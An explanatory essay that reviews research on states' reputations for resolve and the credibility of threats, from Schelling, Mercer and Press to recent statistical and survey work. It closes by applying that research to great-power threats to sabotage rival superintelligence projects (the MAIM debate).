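# Reputation for Resolve and the Credibility of Threats and Promises over Advanced AI

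## What is a reputation for resolve, and how could it make a threat credible?

A reputation for resolve is others' belief, based on a state's past conduct, that it is unlikely to back down in a certain kind of dispute. Leaders have often cited protecting such a reputation as a reason for going to war. In a report to the nation in September 1950, President Harry Truman said that a failure to respond in Korea "would be an open invitation to new acts of aggression elsewhere", a line that opens *Revisiting Reputation* (Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, 2015). The argument depends on other governments watching what the United States did and expecting the same of it next time, and has little to do with Korea itself.

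Resolve is the extent to which a state will risk war to get what it wants in a dispute. Dafoe (2012), in *Resolve, Reputation, and War*, separates it from strength and belligerence, with which it is easily confused, by defining it as the probability that a state will escalate to force given that it is already in a crisis. A weak state may keep out of nearly every dispute and still fight hard in the few it cannot avoid. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, note that usage varies, with some scholars deriving resolve from the value of the stake and the costs of war, and others using the term to mean a willingness to endure costs.

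Credibility is the extent to which others believe that a state will carry out a threat or keep a promise. A resolute state can therefore have little credibility if nobody knows about its resolve. A threat can aim to preserve the status quo (deterrence), such as warning a neighbour not to cross a border, or to change it (compellence), such as ordering the neighbour's army home after it has crossed. Scholars also distinguish general deterrence, which keeps a challenge from arising, from immediate deterrence, which tries to prevent an attack once a crisis has begun.

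### Why one dispute might matter to the next

The economist Thomas Schelling gave Truman's argument its best-known theoretical form in the 1960s. He held that commitments are interdependent because if the United States did not respond to Soviet probes in one region, Soviet leaders would expect it to yield in others and would push harder. Dafoe quotes Schelling's claim that face is "one of the few things worth fighting over."

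As Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo describe it, the claim is that a state's behaviour towards one country in a territorial dispute in Asia should affect how a different country treats it in a dispute about a regime in Europe. They add that the early theorists assumed this more than they argued for it. Pericles made a weaker claim in 431 BCE, when he urged the Athenians to refuse a trivial Spartan demand because conceding out of fear would bring a larger one. His claim is much easier to believe, because the next demand would come from the same opponent.

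*Reputation and Status as Motives for War*, a review article by Dafoe, Renshon and Huth (2014), gives the most careful account of how a belief about a state's resolve affects conflict. It treats conflict as, in many cases, a contest of expectations. If country A could convince country B that A will stand firm, B would back down, and neither would have to fight. The outcome depends partly on what B believes about A (a first-order belief) and partly on what everyone believes that everyone else believes (second-order and higher-order beliefs). These beliefs can differ. For example, two observers may each think a state weak while supposing that the other thinks it strong. Because higher-order beliefs matter, a humiliation does more damage when everybody knows that everybody saw it than when each observer noticed it privately.

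Saying "I will stand firm" is not enough to make a threat credible, since a bluffer would say it too. *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics* (Renshon, Dafoe and Huth, 2018) illustrates the problem with a small game. A challenger decides whether to make a demand, and if it does, a defender resists or gives way. If there is no demand, the defender gets 2 and the challenger 0. If the defender gives way, the challenger gets 1 and the defender 0. If they fight, each loses 1. Once challenged, the defender does better by giving way (0 against −1), and the challenger knows this, so it makes the demand. If the defender could somehow be bound to resist, the challenger would do better to make no demand, and the defender would get 2 without fighting.

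Promises have the same problem. Dafoe examined the possible orderings of payoffs in a game of this shape and found only two in which the ability to commit would change the result. One is the coercion game just described. In the other, a player would cooperate if the partner could be trusted to reciprocate, but the partner gains by cheating, so both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. A reputation can help in either game, but Dafoe suspects that reputations for toughness and trustworthiness may conflict in practice because they depend on different institutions and preferences.

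### Three ways to build a commitment

Dafoe and colleagues describe three ways a reputation can give a state the commitment its threats would otherwise lack. The crudest is a consistent record. A state that fights hard over every challenge to its colonies will eventually gain a reputation for doing so. If that reputation is valuable enough, its leaders have a reason to fight over the next colony even when that colony is worth little. Others who see this reason will believe the state's threat to fight.

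A state may also have a signalling reputation, a reputation for doing what it says it will do. This is far more flexible because its leaders can make a new commitment simply by stating it. They can also attach conditions that no pattern of past behaviour would convey, such as milder treatment for enemies who surrender early. A signalling reputation works for promises as well as threats.

The last way a reputation can add credibility is through bundled expectations, where one act changes what people expect of several traits. Honour is the main example. In many cultures a person loses honour by cowardice, lying or treachery, and any one of these makes others doubt the person's courage, honesty and loyalty alike. A leader who breaks a promise may then look less brave as well as less honest, and so has more to lose by breaking it.

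In each case, leaders would lose something valuable by breaking the commitment. Suppose that a reputation brings a benefit b in every future period, that breaking the commitment would destroy it for good, and that δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight leaders give to the next period relative to this one. The future benefits are then worth δb + δ²b + δ³b and so on, which sums to δb/(1 − δ). Leaders will keep the commitment if the sacrifice it requires now, c, is smaller than that sum. For example, if b = 2 and δ = 0.8, they will keep it when c is below 8. If δ = 0.5, the limit drops to 2. A commitment is much weaker if the leader expects to be out of office next year, cares little about what follows, or has a reputation that would soon recover.

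### An illustrative calculation

The formula assumes that backing down would damage the reputation. A hypothetical example illustrates what this assumption requires. A challenger believes there is a 50% chance that a defender is resolute. Resolute defenders fight 90% of the time and others fight 30% of the time, so the chance of a fight is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. The challenger will act only if that chance is below 0.5, so it does not act.

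Now the defender retreats in a dispute. A resolute state would retreat one time in ten, an irresolute one seven times in ten. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, the chance that the defender is resolute falls from 0.5 to 0.05/0.40, or 0.125. The chance of a fight falls to 0.375, and the challenger moves. Had the defender stood firm, the chance of a fight would have risen to 0.75, a smaller shift than the retreat produced, because the challenger already thought a fight was more likely than a retreat.

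But this assumes that conduct in the old dispute is evidence about conduct in a new one. Let r be the probability that it is. The chance of a fight after a retreat is then 0.6 − 0.225r, and deterrence fails only if r exceeds about 0.44. The value of r was presumably high for Athens and Sparta, but it is unknown for Truman's unnamed "elsewhere". Schelling's interdependence claim is in effect that r is high nearly everywhere.

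### When backing down costs something

Dafoe and colleagues stress that backing down harms a reputation for resolve only where others think resolve is at stake. Their example is the Senkaku islands, which Japan holds and China claims under the name Diaoyu. The United States could leave the islands undefended with little harm to its reputation if nobody thought its commitment to defend Japan included them, but inaction would damage its reputation if people in China, Japan or even Latin America thought it did. American officials can influence that perception by what they say, but they do not control it.

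Audience costs are the penalties a leader faces, at home or abroad, for backing down or breaking a public commitment. In 1994 the political scientist James Fearon argued that domestic audience costs can make a threat more believable. A president who threatens publicly, knowing that voters will punish a retreat, has more to lose by backing down. Making a commitment believable by raising the future penalty for breaking it is usually called tying hands.

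The evidence for Fearon's mechanism is mixed. In survey experiments, people disapprove of leaders who threaten and then retreat, and they disapprove more when the threat was more specific. But Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser found that fewer than 17% of the disputes in the two datasets scholars had mostly used to test the theory on real crises contained a coercive threat. Case studies by Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard suggest that leaders rarely make clear threats, and that the public cares more about policy and national honour than about whether leaders do what they said they would. Dafoe and colleagues think the experiments and the studies of real crises are consistent if audience costs arise from any retreat that affects the nation's honour, even when no one made a threat. That seems right as a reading of Fearon, who wrote of lost "credibility, face, or honor", but it makes audience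 costs harder to test because researchers must judge which of a leader's actions put national honour at stake.

Dafoe and colleagues consider it largely futile to debate whether leaders value a reputation for resolve in itself or for what it brings them. The most effective threats are automatic, and pride or rage can make a threat automatic when calculation would not. If the United States had answered a Soviet attack on Europe with a suicidal nuclear strike, it might have acted from pure emotion. The disposition to respond that way might still have been sensible to have beforehand, because it deterred such an attack.

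The game from Renshon and colleagues shows why conduct alone seldom reveals whether a defender is resolved. A few defenders are "intrinsically honorable" and would always rather fight than yield, the rest are materialists, and a second challenger follows the first. A materialist may fight the first challenger to appear honorable. Fighting lowers its payoff by 1 now and raises its later payoff by 2 if the second challenger is deterred. With a discount factor of δ = 0.75, fighting is worthwhile if the chance of deterrence is at least two in three. Below δ = 0.5, it is never worthwhile. In the equilibrium where materialists bluff, exactly half of the defenders who resist the first challenge are bluffing. Materialists stop bluffing only in the last round, when they have no future payoff to protect, and governments seldom know when they are in that round.

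If emotional, damaging and even disastrous conduct can all be consistent with rational reputation-building, then examples of such conduct cannot show that reputations are worth what leaders sacrifice for them.

### Do leaders act as if reputation matters?

Almost the only thing the whole field agrees on is that leaders care about their reputation for resolve. *What American Credibility Myth?* (Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo 2016) cites a 1965 Defense Department memo that put 70 percent of the case for staying in Vietnam on protecting America's reputation. Such quotations are easy to collect, but they are weak evidence because leaders can use reputation as a respectable public excuse for a policy they want on other grounds. Better tests look for situations where leaders have more reason to care about reputation and check whether they behave differently.

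A state that gives in to a threat loses reputation, but the loss matters only if someone will exploit it later. *Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining* (Sechser 2018) examined more than 200 coercive threats and found that states gave in more readily when they had less reason to expect future challenges. The same logic may explain why powerful states have a poor record with compellent threats, the puzzle addressed in *Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010). Targets may resist because conceding to a strong neighbour invites the next demand, and the neighbour may underestimate how much the target minds conceding.

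Dafoe pointed out that Sechser's 2007 dissertation, on a closely related argument, has a weakness common to historical data of this sort. The dissertation counted a threat as successful only if the target complied fully and fewer than 100 people died. Strong or nearby challengers can kill 100 people more easily, so their threats could look less successful for reasons unrelated to reputation. Dafoe could not say whether this drove the results.

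Dafoe and Caughey (2016), in *Honor and War*, used a source of variation less affected by strategy, namely where American presidents came from. About a third grew up in the South, where psychologists have documented a culture of honour. In experiments, Southerners reacted to an insult with more anger than other Americans and behaved more aggressively afterwards. Under Southern presidents, international disputes were twice as likely to involve the use of force, lasted twice as long on average and were three times as likely to end in an American victory.

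An earlier version of the study, in Dafoe's dissertation, covers 192 disputes between the United States and a single opponent from 1816 to 2001, each involving at least a threat or show of force. It codes eleven presidents as Southern. To see whether chance could produce the pattern, Dafoe and Caughey repeatedly shuffled the label "Southern" at random among the presidents. In about 3% of the shuffles, the data fit the theory as well as the real data did.

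Southern presidents entered about 1.6 disputes a year, no more than other presidents. This counts against the simplest rival explanation, that they were more warlike. It also fits the theory, since a leader who dreads backing down has reason both to avoid disputes and to see them through. However, there were only eleven Southern presidents, and they were not randomly assigned to office, although three took office because a non-Southern predecessor died unexpectedly.

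All of this concerns the leaders who worry about their reputations, and it doesn't show whether their rivals draw the inferences those leaders fear. The political scientists Jonathan Mercer and Daryl Press doubt that rivals do.

### Whose reputation is it?

If rivals do draw inferences when a president retreats, they may think less of the president or of the United States. If reputations belong to leaders, a country can escape a bad reputation by changing its leader, and a reputation gained by fighting a war lasts only until that leader leaves office, whereas if reputations belong to countries, the next government inherits them.

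In their theory of influence-specific reputations, Renshon and colleagues propose that observers should attach a reputation to whoever has most influence over the decision, because observers want accurate predictions. They should learn mostly about the dictator from a dictator's conduct, but more about the country from the conduct of a prime minister constrained by a cabinet and parliament.

They tested it in two survey experiments on Americans hired through Amazon's online labour marketplace. In the first, 1,804 people read about a territorial dispute between Country A and Country B. The researchers randomly varied whether A had stood firm or backed down in earlier crises with B, whether A's present leader or a predecessor had been in charge then, whether that leader had "complete" or "very little" control of foreign policy, and which side was stronger. Participants then estimated how likely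 A was to back down this time. The second experiment had the same structure but used a detailed scenario of a confrontation between the United States and Iran, adapted from a Brookings Institution war game.

| | Countries A and B | United States and Iran |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of standing firm, after backing down before | 35% | 32% |
| Estimated chance of standing firm, after standing firm before | 80% | 66% |
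| Extra effect of the past if the same leader is still in office and has little influence | 16 points | 5 points |
| Extra effect of the past if the same leader is still in office and has great influence | 24 points | 11 points |

Past behaviour made a very large difference, in the first experiment regardless of which side was stronger. Most of the effect remained after a change of leader. The effect was larger when the leader stayed the same, and the increase was greater for powerful leaders, as the theory predicts. In the abstract experiment, even leaders with very little control acquired some reputation of their own.

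The sizes of these effects deserve less trust than their directions. Respondents read the history in a short text, whereas a foreign minister in a crisis has many other things to consider and may not think of it. Renshon and colleagues expect officials to reason at least as carefully as the public, but they allow that expert knowledge of a country could make officials rely less on its past behavior. The first experiment is also a limited test of Schelling's claim. A's earlier crises were with B, the same opponent, so r was about as high as it can be, and the result supports Pericles's argument more than Truman's.

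Evidence from real disputes suggests even more strongly that reputation attaches to the country. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found that a change of leader did little to protect a state with a bad reputation from new challenges. The two findings are compatible if the leader's share of the reputation is modest and hard to detect in historical data. People may also give a leader's influence much more weight when a researcher has just described it than when they have to work it out themselves.

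## Do leaders judge their opponents by past behaviour?

Truman feared what other governments would conclude if the United States did nothing in Korea. *Credibility and War Powers* (Sitaraman, 2014) summarises Jonathan Mercer's later research on what those governments were thinking. Dean Acheson, Truman's secretary of state, believed that the Western European allies were in "near-panic" over whether America would act. But in London, Korea was fourth on the Cabinet's agenda, and some ministers could not find it on the map. The French worried that the Americans would be too resolute and start a world war over a place of little strategic value.

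Acheson seems to have misread the enemy too. He feared that Chinese leaders thought the United States too weak to make a stand, according to a 2013 article by Mercer quoted in Appel's *America's Reputation Isn't On The Line*. Mao in fact believed that the Americans meant to destroy his revolution, perhaps with nuclear weapons. But these governments formed their views while the United States was deciding to fight or already fighting, so those views do not show what London, Paris or Beijing would have concluded if Truman had stayed out, which was what worried Acheson.

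### Character and circumstances

Mercer's *Reputation and International Politics* (1996) sets out a general theory that starts by defining reputation narrowly, as a judgement about someone's character that an observer uses to predict what that person will do. Mercer's *Rationality and Psychology in International Politics* (2005) gives the example of a burning building. Staying inside reveals something about a person's character, but running out does not, because nearly anyone would run.

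Past conduct creates a reputation only if the observer attributes it to the actor's character and expects that character to produce similar conduct in a different situation. If the observer attributes a retreat to circumstances, such as an unprepared army or low stakes, no reputation forms, because the circumstances may be different next time.

Mercer then argues that people tend to explain behaviour they dislike by character and behaviour they like by circumstances. If a state stands firm in a crisis, its adversary, which wanted it to give way, puts the firmness down to character and may expect more of it. If the state backs down, the adversary gets what it wanted, puts the retreat down to circumstances, and has no particular reason to expect another. An ally watching the same crisis usually wants the state to stand firm. If it does, the ally puts the firmness down to circumstances and learns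 little about what the state will do next time. If it backs down, the ally is dismayed and may conclude that its partner is irresolute.

In Mercer's theory, adversaries can come to see a state as resolute but not as irresolute, while the reverse is true of allies. Short summaries of the theory tend to omit this. Mercer himself wrote in a 2013 article that "reputations do not matter", although his theory allows for two of the four possible reputations. Those two give a government some reason to be firm, since firmness might convince adversaries that it is resolute and a retreat might convince allies that it is not. Mercer's advice against fighting for a reputation depends on such reputations being rare, which only historical evidence can establish.

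Mercer's historical evidence comes from three crises before the First World War: the First Moroccan Crisis of 1905–06, the crisis that followed Austria-Hungary's annexation of Bosnia-Herzegovina in 1908, and the Agadir Crisis of 1911, also over Morocco. When Germany backed down, Britain, France and Russia attributed its defeats to the situation. Sitaraman reports that, so far as they considered Germany's record at all, they thought its past defeats made it more likely to carry out future threats. This is still an inference from past behaviour, but the opposite of the one Schelling expected.

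Mercer thinks that reasoning of this kind has no natural end. After Barack Obama threatened Syria over chemical weapons, Bashar al-Assad might have taken a retreat as a sign that Obama would retreat again. Or he might have expected Obama to be firm the next time, because a second retreat would be too damaging. Or he might have suspected that Obama was relying on that belief to bluff. Game theorists would answer that the regress stops at an equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its strategy. That works in principle, but many games have several equilibria. Dafoe and colleagues think that history, culture and psychology help determine which one people settle on, so the mathematics alone cannot predict what Assad would infer.

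### What Press found in the archives

Daryl Press focused less on psychology and more on the evidence leaders use to decide whether to believe a threat. His *Calculating Credibility* (2005) compares two main answers. According to past-actions theory, a state's credibility depends on its record of keeping or breaking commitments. According to current-calculus theory, it depends on whether the state has the power to carry out the current threat and enough at stake to make doing so worthwhile.

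If past-actions theory is right, officials privately debating whether an opponent is serious should bring up what it did last time, and take its threats less seriously after each bluff. If current-calculus theory is right, they should talk about the balance of forces and what the opponent stands to lose, and believe its threats more as its position improves. Press read thousands of pages of documents on three sets of crises. In each set, the same countries confronted each other repeatedly within a few years over similar issues, so past behaviour should have been about as informative as it ever is.

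Britain and France repeatedly gave way to Germany in the 1930s. Press (2004), in *The Credibility of Power*, found that German leaders nevertheless believed British and French threats when the military balance favoured the Allies, and dismissed them when it shifted towards Germany. In deliberations from 1938 and 1939, they almost never mentioned the earlier retreats. If Press is right, appeasement was a mistake mainly because it let Germany become stronger, rather than because it damaged the Allies' reputation.

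The Berlin crises of 1958–61 look like even stronger evidence against past-actions theory. The Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, set six-month deadlines for the Western allies to leave West Berlin, threatened to cut off access to the city, and backed down every time. American and British officials still took these threats more seriously as the Soviet nuclear arsenal grew. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the Soviet Union threatened to attack Berlin if the United States used force against Cuba. American leaders strongly believed that Khrushchev would not back down, and they hardly mentioned his record of bluffing.

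The Berlin evidence shows that growing Soviet power outweighed whatever credibility Khrushchev lost by bluffing. It can't show that he lost none, because nobody knows how credible he would have been with the same missiles if he had never bluffed. For that stronger claim, Press relies on the officials' silence about the bluffs. Ted Hopf reached a similar conclusion about Soviet leaders, finding that they did not think the American withdrawal from Vietnam had reduced American credibility.

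In *What causes credibility?*, a 2001 doctoral thesis on Berlin and Cuba, Press reports that American and British officials worried constantly about their own reputation and expected the Soviets to judge them by it, yet did not judge the Soviet Union by its record.

In *Emotion and Strategy in the Korean War*, Mercer (2013) argues that leaders worry needlessly about their reputations because people treat emotion as evidence about the world. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo suggest that leaders may worry because reputations are real and the sceptics have failed to find them. They point out that the worry can be sincere as well as rhetorical. Mikhail Gorbachev, for instance, acknowledged that possible damage to the Soviet Union's reputation was among the most important objections to leaving Afghanistan. But sincere worry doesn't show that reputations are real, because leaders can be mistaken.

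### What the documents may leave out

Press treats past actions and present interests as rival explanations. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo think this is the wrong comparison, because governments often work out each other's interests from past behaviour. A state that gives up a territory without a fight suggests that it values the territory less than it fears the fighting. Foreign officials who have drawn that conclusion can later say "they don't care enough about this to fight" without mentioning the past, and a historian might then count the remark as evidence for current-calculus theory. Press accepts that using an opponent's record to judge its interests would be evidence that reputation matters, but pays much less attention to this indirect influence than to explicit mentions of the past.

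Part of the dispute is therefore about how to define reputation. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo would count a belief about another state's interests as a reputation if it came from past behaviour, but Mercer would not, because it is not a belief about character. The distinction hardly matters to a leader deciding whether to back down, because retreat has a disadvantage under either definition if rivals will expect less resistance next time.

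Their main example is Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982. The Argentine foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, thought that Britain had dealt with colonial problems by negotiation rather than force since the Suez crisis of 1956. The latest case was Rhodesia, where he believed Britain had abandoned 600,000 of its subjects. The junta concluded that Britain would not fight for the Falklands.

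Argentine leaders discussed this history before the invasion. Once the crisis began, their representatives talked about how little Britain valued the islands, so a historian who read only the documents from the crisis would find no direct sign that reputation mattered. The Argentines had drawn the wrong lesson, because the British did not regard the Falklands as just another colony. The example relies largely on the account of one minister, who had reason to make a decision that went badly look sensible. But it is at least a clear case of a government that appears to have used a rival's past behaviour to decide whether to attack.

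Dafoe and colleagues raise a broader problem with documents. People seldom say what everyone in the room already knows, and at the start of a crisis everyone usually knows the opponent's reputation, so minutes and memoranda would underrepresent it. This is plausible, but American officials in 1962 also knew that the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons, and they still talked about them. If officials repeat familiar facts about power but leave out familiar facts about past conduct, they are probably thinking less about past conduct.

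The selection of cases may matter more. A challenger that believes in its opponent's resolve may never start a crisis, so a strong reputation would have much of its effect in years when no crisis occurred. Once a crisis begins, troop movements and diplomatic messages give both sides newer information. Leaders also choose when to retreat. If they retreat mainly where it will do little harm, the retreats that historians can study will look harmless even if reputation is very important elsewhere. Press has pointed out that statistical studies also have a selection problem, because aggressors disproportionately challenge states they expect to back down.

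### Counting challenges

If reputation matters most before a crisis, researchers should look at how often other states start one. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo did this in a 2015 study, using a dataset of 2,332 militarized disputes from 1816 to 2001 that ranged from threats and border violations to wars. For each pair of states in each year, they recorded whether one had started a dispute with the other. They distinguished who started it because a state that has just backed down may start a dispute itself to restore its image. Had they counted all disputes alike, they might have mistaken this for other states taking advantage of its weakness.

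They used only the two kinds of outcome whose meaning seemed clear. A state acquired a bad reputation if it yielded without using force, and a good one if it used force and achieved its full aims. Other outcomes are harder to interpret. Egypt, for example, lost the 1973 war with Israel but showed that it would fight a stronger opponent. The score for each kind of reputation was 1 in the year after the dispute and fell by 0.1 a year until it reached zero.

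| Comparison | Difference in the chance of a new challenge |
|---|---|
| Yielded last year, compared with not yielding for ten years | More than twice as high |
| The same, leaving out challengers to which the state had yielded | About 60% higher |
| Yielded over territory last year, new territorial challenges only | More than 15 times as high |
| No victory for ten years, compared with a victory last year | 50% higher |

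The first result controls for military capability, distance, alliances, democracy and the number of disputes the state had recently been in. Without the control for recent disputes, the increase was more than two and a half times, which suggests that part of the apparent effect came from some states being in more disputes than others. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found similar results using a different dataset of crises. A change of leader did not erase the effect.

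These results support a moderate version of Schelling's claim. States outside the original dispute do seem to notice it, but they respond less strongly than the state that won the concession. Yielding over something other than territory had a far smaller effect on territorial challenges than yielding over territory did, and the evidence for that smaller effect fell just short of the usual statistical standard. The findings also go against half of Mercer's theory. The theory allows an adversary to credit a state with resolve, so it can explain why victors face fewer challenges. But it also predicts that adversaries won't treat a state that yielded as an easier target, and apparently they do treat it as one.

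### Outcomes or perceptions?

Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain objected in *Doubling Down on Reputation* (War on the Rocks, 2016) that Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's study does not measure reputation. They define a reputation as a perception, but they recorded who won or lost an earlier dispute. In Chamberlain's view, they have shown only that a state that is good at winning disputes is less likely to be in another.

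The objection is strongest for victories, which demonstrate military strength as well as resolve, as Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo concede. It is weaker for states that yielded without fighting, since they have not suffered a defeat that exposed their weakness, and the study controls for capabilities. But its measure of capabilities is an index of population, economy and armed forces, which would miss other sources of weakness. For example, a government in visible political turmoil might yield one year and attract a challenger the next because of the turmoil. An unsettled territorial claim could also produce both a retreat and a later challenge, which might account for some of the fifteenfold increase. The effect of yielding remained when Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo compared each pair of states with itself over time, but that comparison removes permanent differences between pairs, not changes like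 these.

Chamberlain's evidence is about compellent threats. The United States carried out these threats in every crisis Chamberlain studied between 1945 and 2007, but after the Cold War they failed more often than they succeeded. A record of carrying out threats was not enough to make opponents give in. Saddam Hussein expected the United States to attack Iraq in 2003 and still refused.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo reply that Saddam based his refusal on the American record. He noted that the United States had left Lebanon soon after an attack killed marines there in 1983, stopped short of Baghdad in 1991, withdrawn from Somalia, and been reluctant to risk casualties over Kosovo in 1999. He concluded that Americans would not accept the losses needed to overthrow his government. Saddam seems to have learned something close to the lesson President Bill Clinton had warned about in October 1993. In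 a speech quoted in the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *In Practice*, Clinton said a retreat in Somalia would teach aggressors that killing Americans was the way to change American policy.

The two sides agree about Saddam more than they admit. Chamberlain distinguishes a state's willingness to start military action from its willingness to bear the burdens of a war and to inflict violence on the enemy. Saddam thought the United States was quite willing to start military action but not willing enough to do the other two. A powerful state can carry out air strikes with little sacrifice, so others learn little from repeated strikes about whether it would accept heavy casualties. Saddam used the American record to form his judgement, but that record did not support the general conclusion that American threats would succeed because the United States had carried out earlier ones.

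Saddam's views are also hard for Mercer's theory to explain, because he welcomed American retreats and still saw weakness in them. *Militant Islam and the Futile Fight for Reputation* (2007) similarly argues that militant Islamists, judging American and Soviet interventions since the 1980s, could take a welcome retreat as a sign of irresolution, while bias kept them from crediting either superpower with resolve when it stood firm. Mercer's theory predicts that adversaries will do the reverse. If some adversaries think this way, fighting will not convince them of a state's resolve, and the state cannot count on them to excuse a retreat.

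### Which cues do observers use?

In *How Do Observers Assess Resolve?* (2021), Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo randomly varied the features of countries in hypothetical disputes and asked members of the American public to judge which would stand firm. This experiment came closer than historical research can to changing one fact about a crisis while keeping everything else the same. Capabilities, stakes, signals and past actions all had a substantial influence. Respondents also thought democracies less resolved than autocracies, which counts against the idea that audience costs make democratic leaders' threats more credible. If leaders reason at all like these respondents, Press was right that power and interests matter but gave too little weight to past behaviour.

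Danielle Lupton's recent book on leaders' reputations, the subject of H-Diplo's *RJISSF Roundtable 14-12* (2023), combines survey experiments with case studies that include Presidents Eisenhower and Kennedy. It concludes that leaders and states have independent reputations. This fits the theory of influence-specific reputations better than it fits Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's result on changes of leader.

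In *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security*, Jervis, Yarhi-Milo and Casler (2020) reviewed several of the newer books and judged them an important step towards consensus that reputation matters. Yarhi-Milo had argued for that conclusion since 2015, so she was not a neutral judge. The reviewers also criticised the new work for concentrating on resolve at the expense of other kinds of reputation, and for not fully explaining how observers draw their inferences. They suggested that psychology, which was Mercer's starting point, could fill some of the gaps.

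The American withdrawal from Afghanistan in 2021 is a promising case for comparing the theories, because allies and adversaries all saw the same retreat. Schelling's argument implies that both should have lowered their estimates of American resolve. Mercer's implies that only allies who regretted the withdrawal should have done so. Press would expect little change in either group, because leaving Afghanistan did not much alter American power or interests in Europe and East Asia. Surveys can measure opinion in allied countries, but testing the predictions about adversaries requires records of what officials said privately in Moscow and Beijing, which are unlikely to open for decades.

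## Can rival states make credible threats and promises about advanced AI?

Governments may come to see advanced AI as a contest in which losing would be permanent. They may fear that one state will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it impose its preferred outcomes on all rivals and keep that position. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses an older definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an advantage sufficient for "complete world domination".

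Nobody knows whether AI could give one state a decisive lead over its rivals. The leading state would have to prevent nuclear retaliation, and its rivals might catch up or steal the technology. But a government that suspects such a lead is possible has a reason to act early. A state that is behind may threaten to stop the leader's project, and the leader may promise not to use its lead to destroy its rivals.

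### The threat to sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses the term Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) for the threat that states will disable a rival's project to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rivals have reason to act before the project is finished, because a state that controlled a superintelligence would have them at its mercy, and one that lost control of it would endanger everyone. They could use covert sabotage, open cyberattacks or, in the extreme, military strikes. A state that expects this should not make a bid for dominance.

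The name MAIM (Mutual Assured AI Malfunction) recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side could destroy the other even after being attacked. States threaten retaliation under nuclear deterrence, but under MAIM they threaten to act first. Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM already describes the situation between the major powers, because large data centres are hard to defend. They also think states need to maintain it, and recommend that rivals make clear how they would escalate, allow inspections, and refrain from fortifying their data centres. The precedent is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which preserved mutual vulnerability by limiting missile defences. Each side's readiness to sabotage must also be common knowledge, so the proposal depends on the higher-order beliefs that Dafoe and colleagues describe.

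Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, reduces the argument to three claims, with the United States as the leader and China as the challenger:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
2. China will therefore take action that delays American AI by at least six months.
3. The United States will then back down rather than risk a world war.

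Delaney gives these claims probabilities of about 70%, 60% and 60%, each assuming the ones before it, which makes about 25% for all three.

The last claim is about resolve. MAIM would restrain the United States only if China were resolute enough to attack and the United States were not resolute enough to carry on regardless. Delaney notes that China is less likely to act if it expects a strong American response. The two 60% figures are therefore closely connected, and an American reputation for resolve could lower the chances of both Chinese sabotage and American retreat.

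### Would anyone believe it?

A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argue that a state could approach superintelligence in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. Rivals might also be unable to tell how far a project had progressed. Hendrycks has suggested fully automated AI research as a red line, but *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objects that this leaves very little time to detect a violation and respond. Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to make states accept them. MIRI calls this circular because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish a violation it cannot see.

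The critics also doubt that sabotage would work. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's projects, but both continued more slowly. The victim could also threaten to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear retaliation.

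Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that deterrence does not need precise red lines. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Where a threat is unclear, a state can use early, limited sabotage to signal that a rival has gone too far. They also expect automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond.

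The power grid is a weak example. Rivals may never have wanted to attack it, and they lose nothing by leaving it alone, whereas a state that stops AI research gives up something valuable that it is already doing. If a rival objects only once a project is well under way, its threat is compellent, and compellent threats have a poor record even when powerful states make them.

Hendrycks and Khoja quote another objection, from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, that a state loses about as much by halting a project as by having a rival wreck it. As a hypothetical example, suppose the project is worth V, the rival carries out its threat with probability t, and sabotage then succeeds with probability s. Carrying on is worth (1 − ts)V and stopping is worth nothing, so the state carries on unless sabotage is certain. To deter the state, the rival must threaten an additional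 punishment P, with tP greater than (1 − ts)V. If V = 8 and both probabilities are 0.5, P must exceed 12. If t rises to 0.9, P need only exceed about 5.

Credibility therefore matters a great deal, but mainly for threats to punish, which MIRI considers more likely to escalate than threats that only block the project. A state has more reason to stop if it gets something in return. Delaney thinks that if China were worried enough to attack, it would probably also agree to limit its own AI. Hendrycks and Khoja add that sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined state, because that state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would reveal its intentions.

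### Power, interests and the record

Mercer and Press developed their theories long before anyone proposed MAIM, so we can only infer what those theories imply for it. On Press's view, the credibility of a Chinese threat would depend on whether China had the power to do the damage and an interest vital enough to justify the risk, not on its past record. A government that feared for its survival would have such an interest.

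However, that interest would be harder to judge than the Soviet interest in Berlin, because it depends on what Chinese leaders expect AI to do. Delaney notes that influential people in China appear more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If officials in Washington think Beijing does not believe in the danger, they will doubt its threats even if the danger is real.

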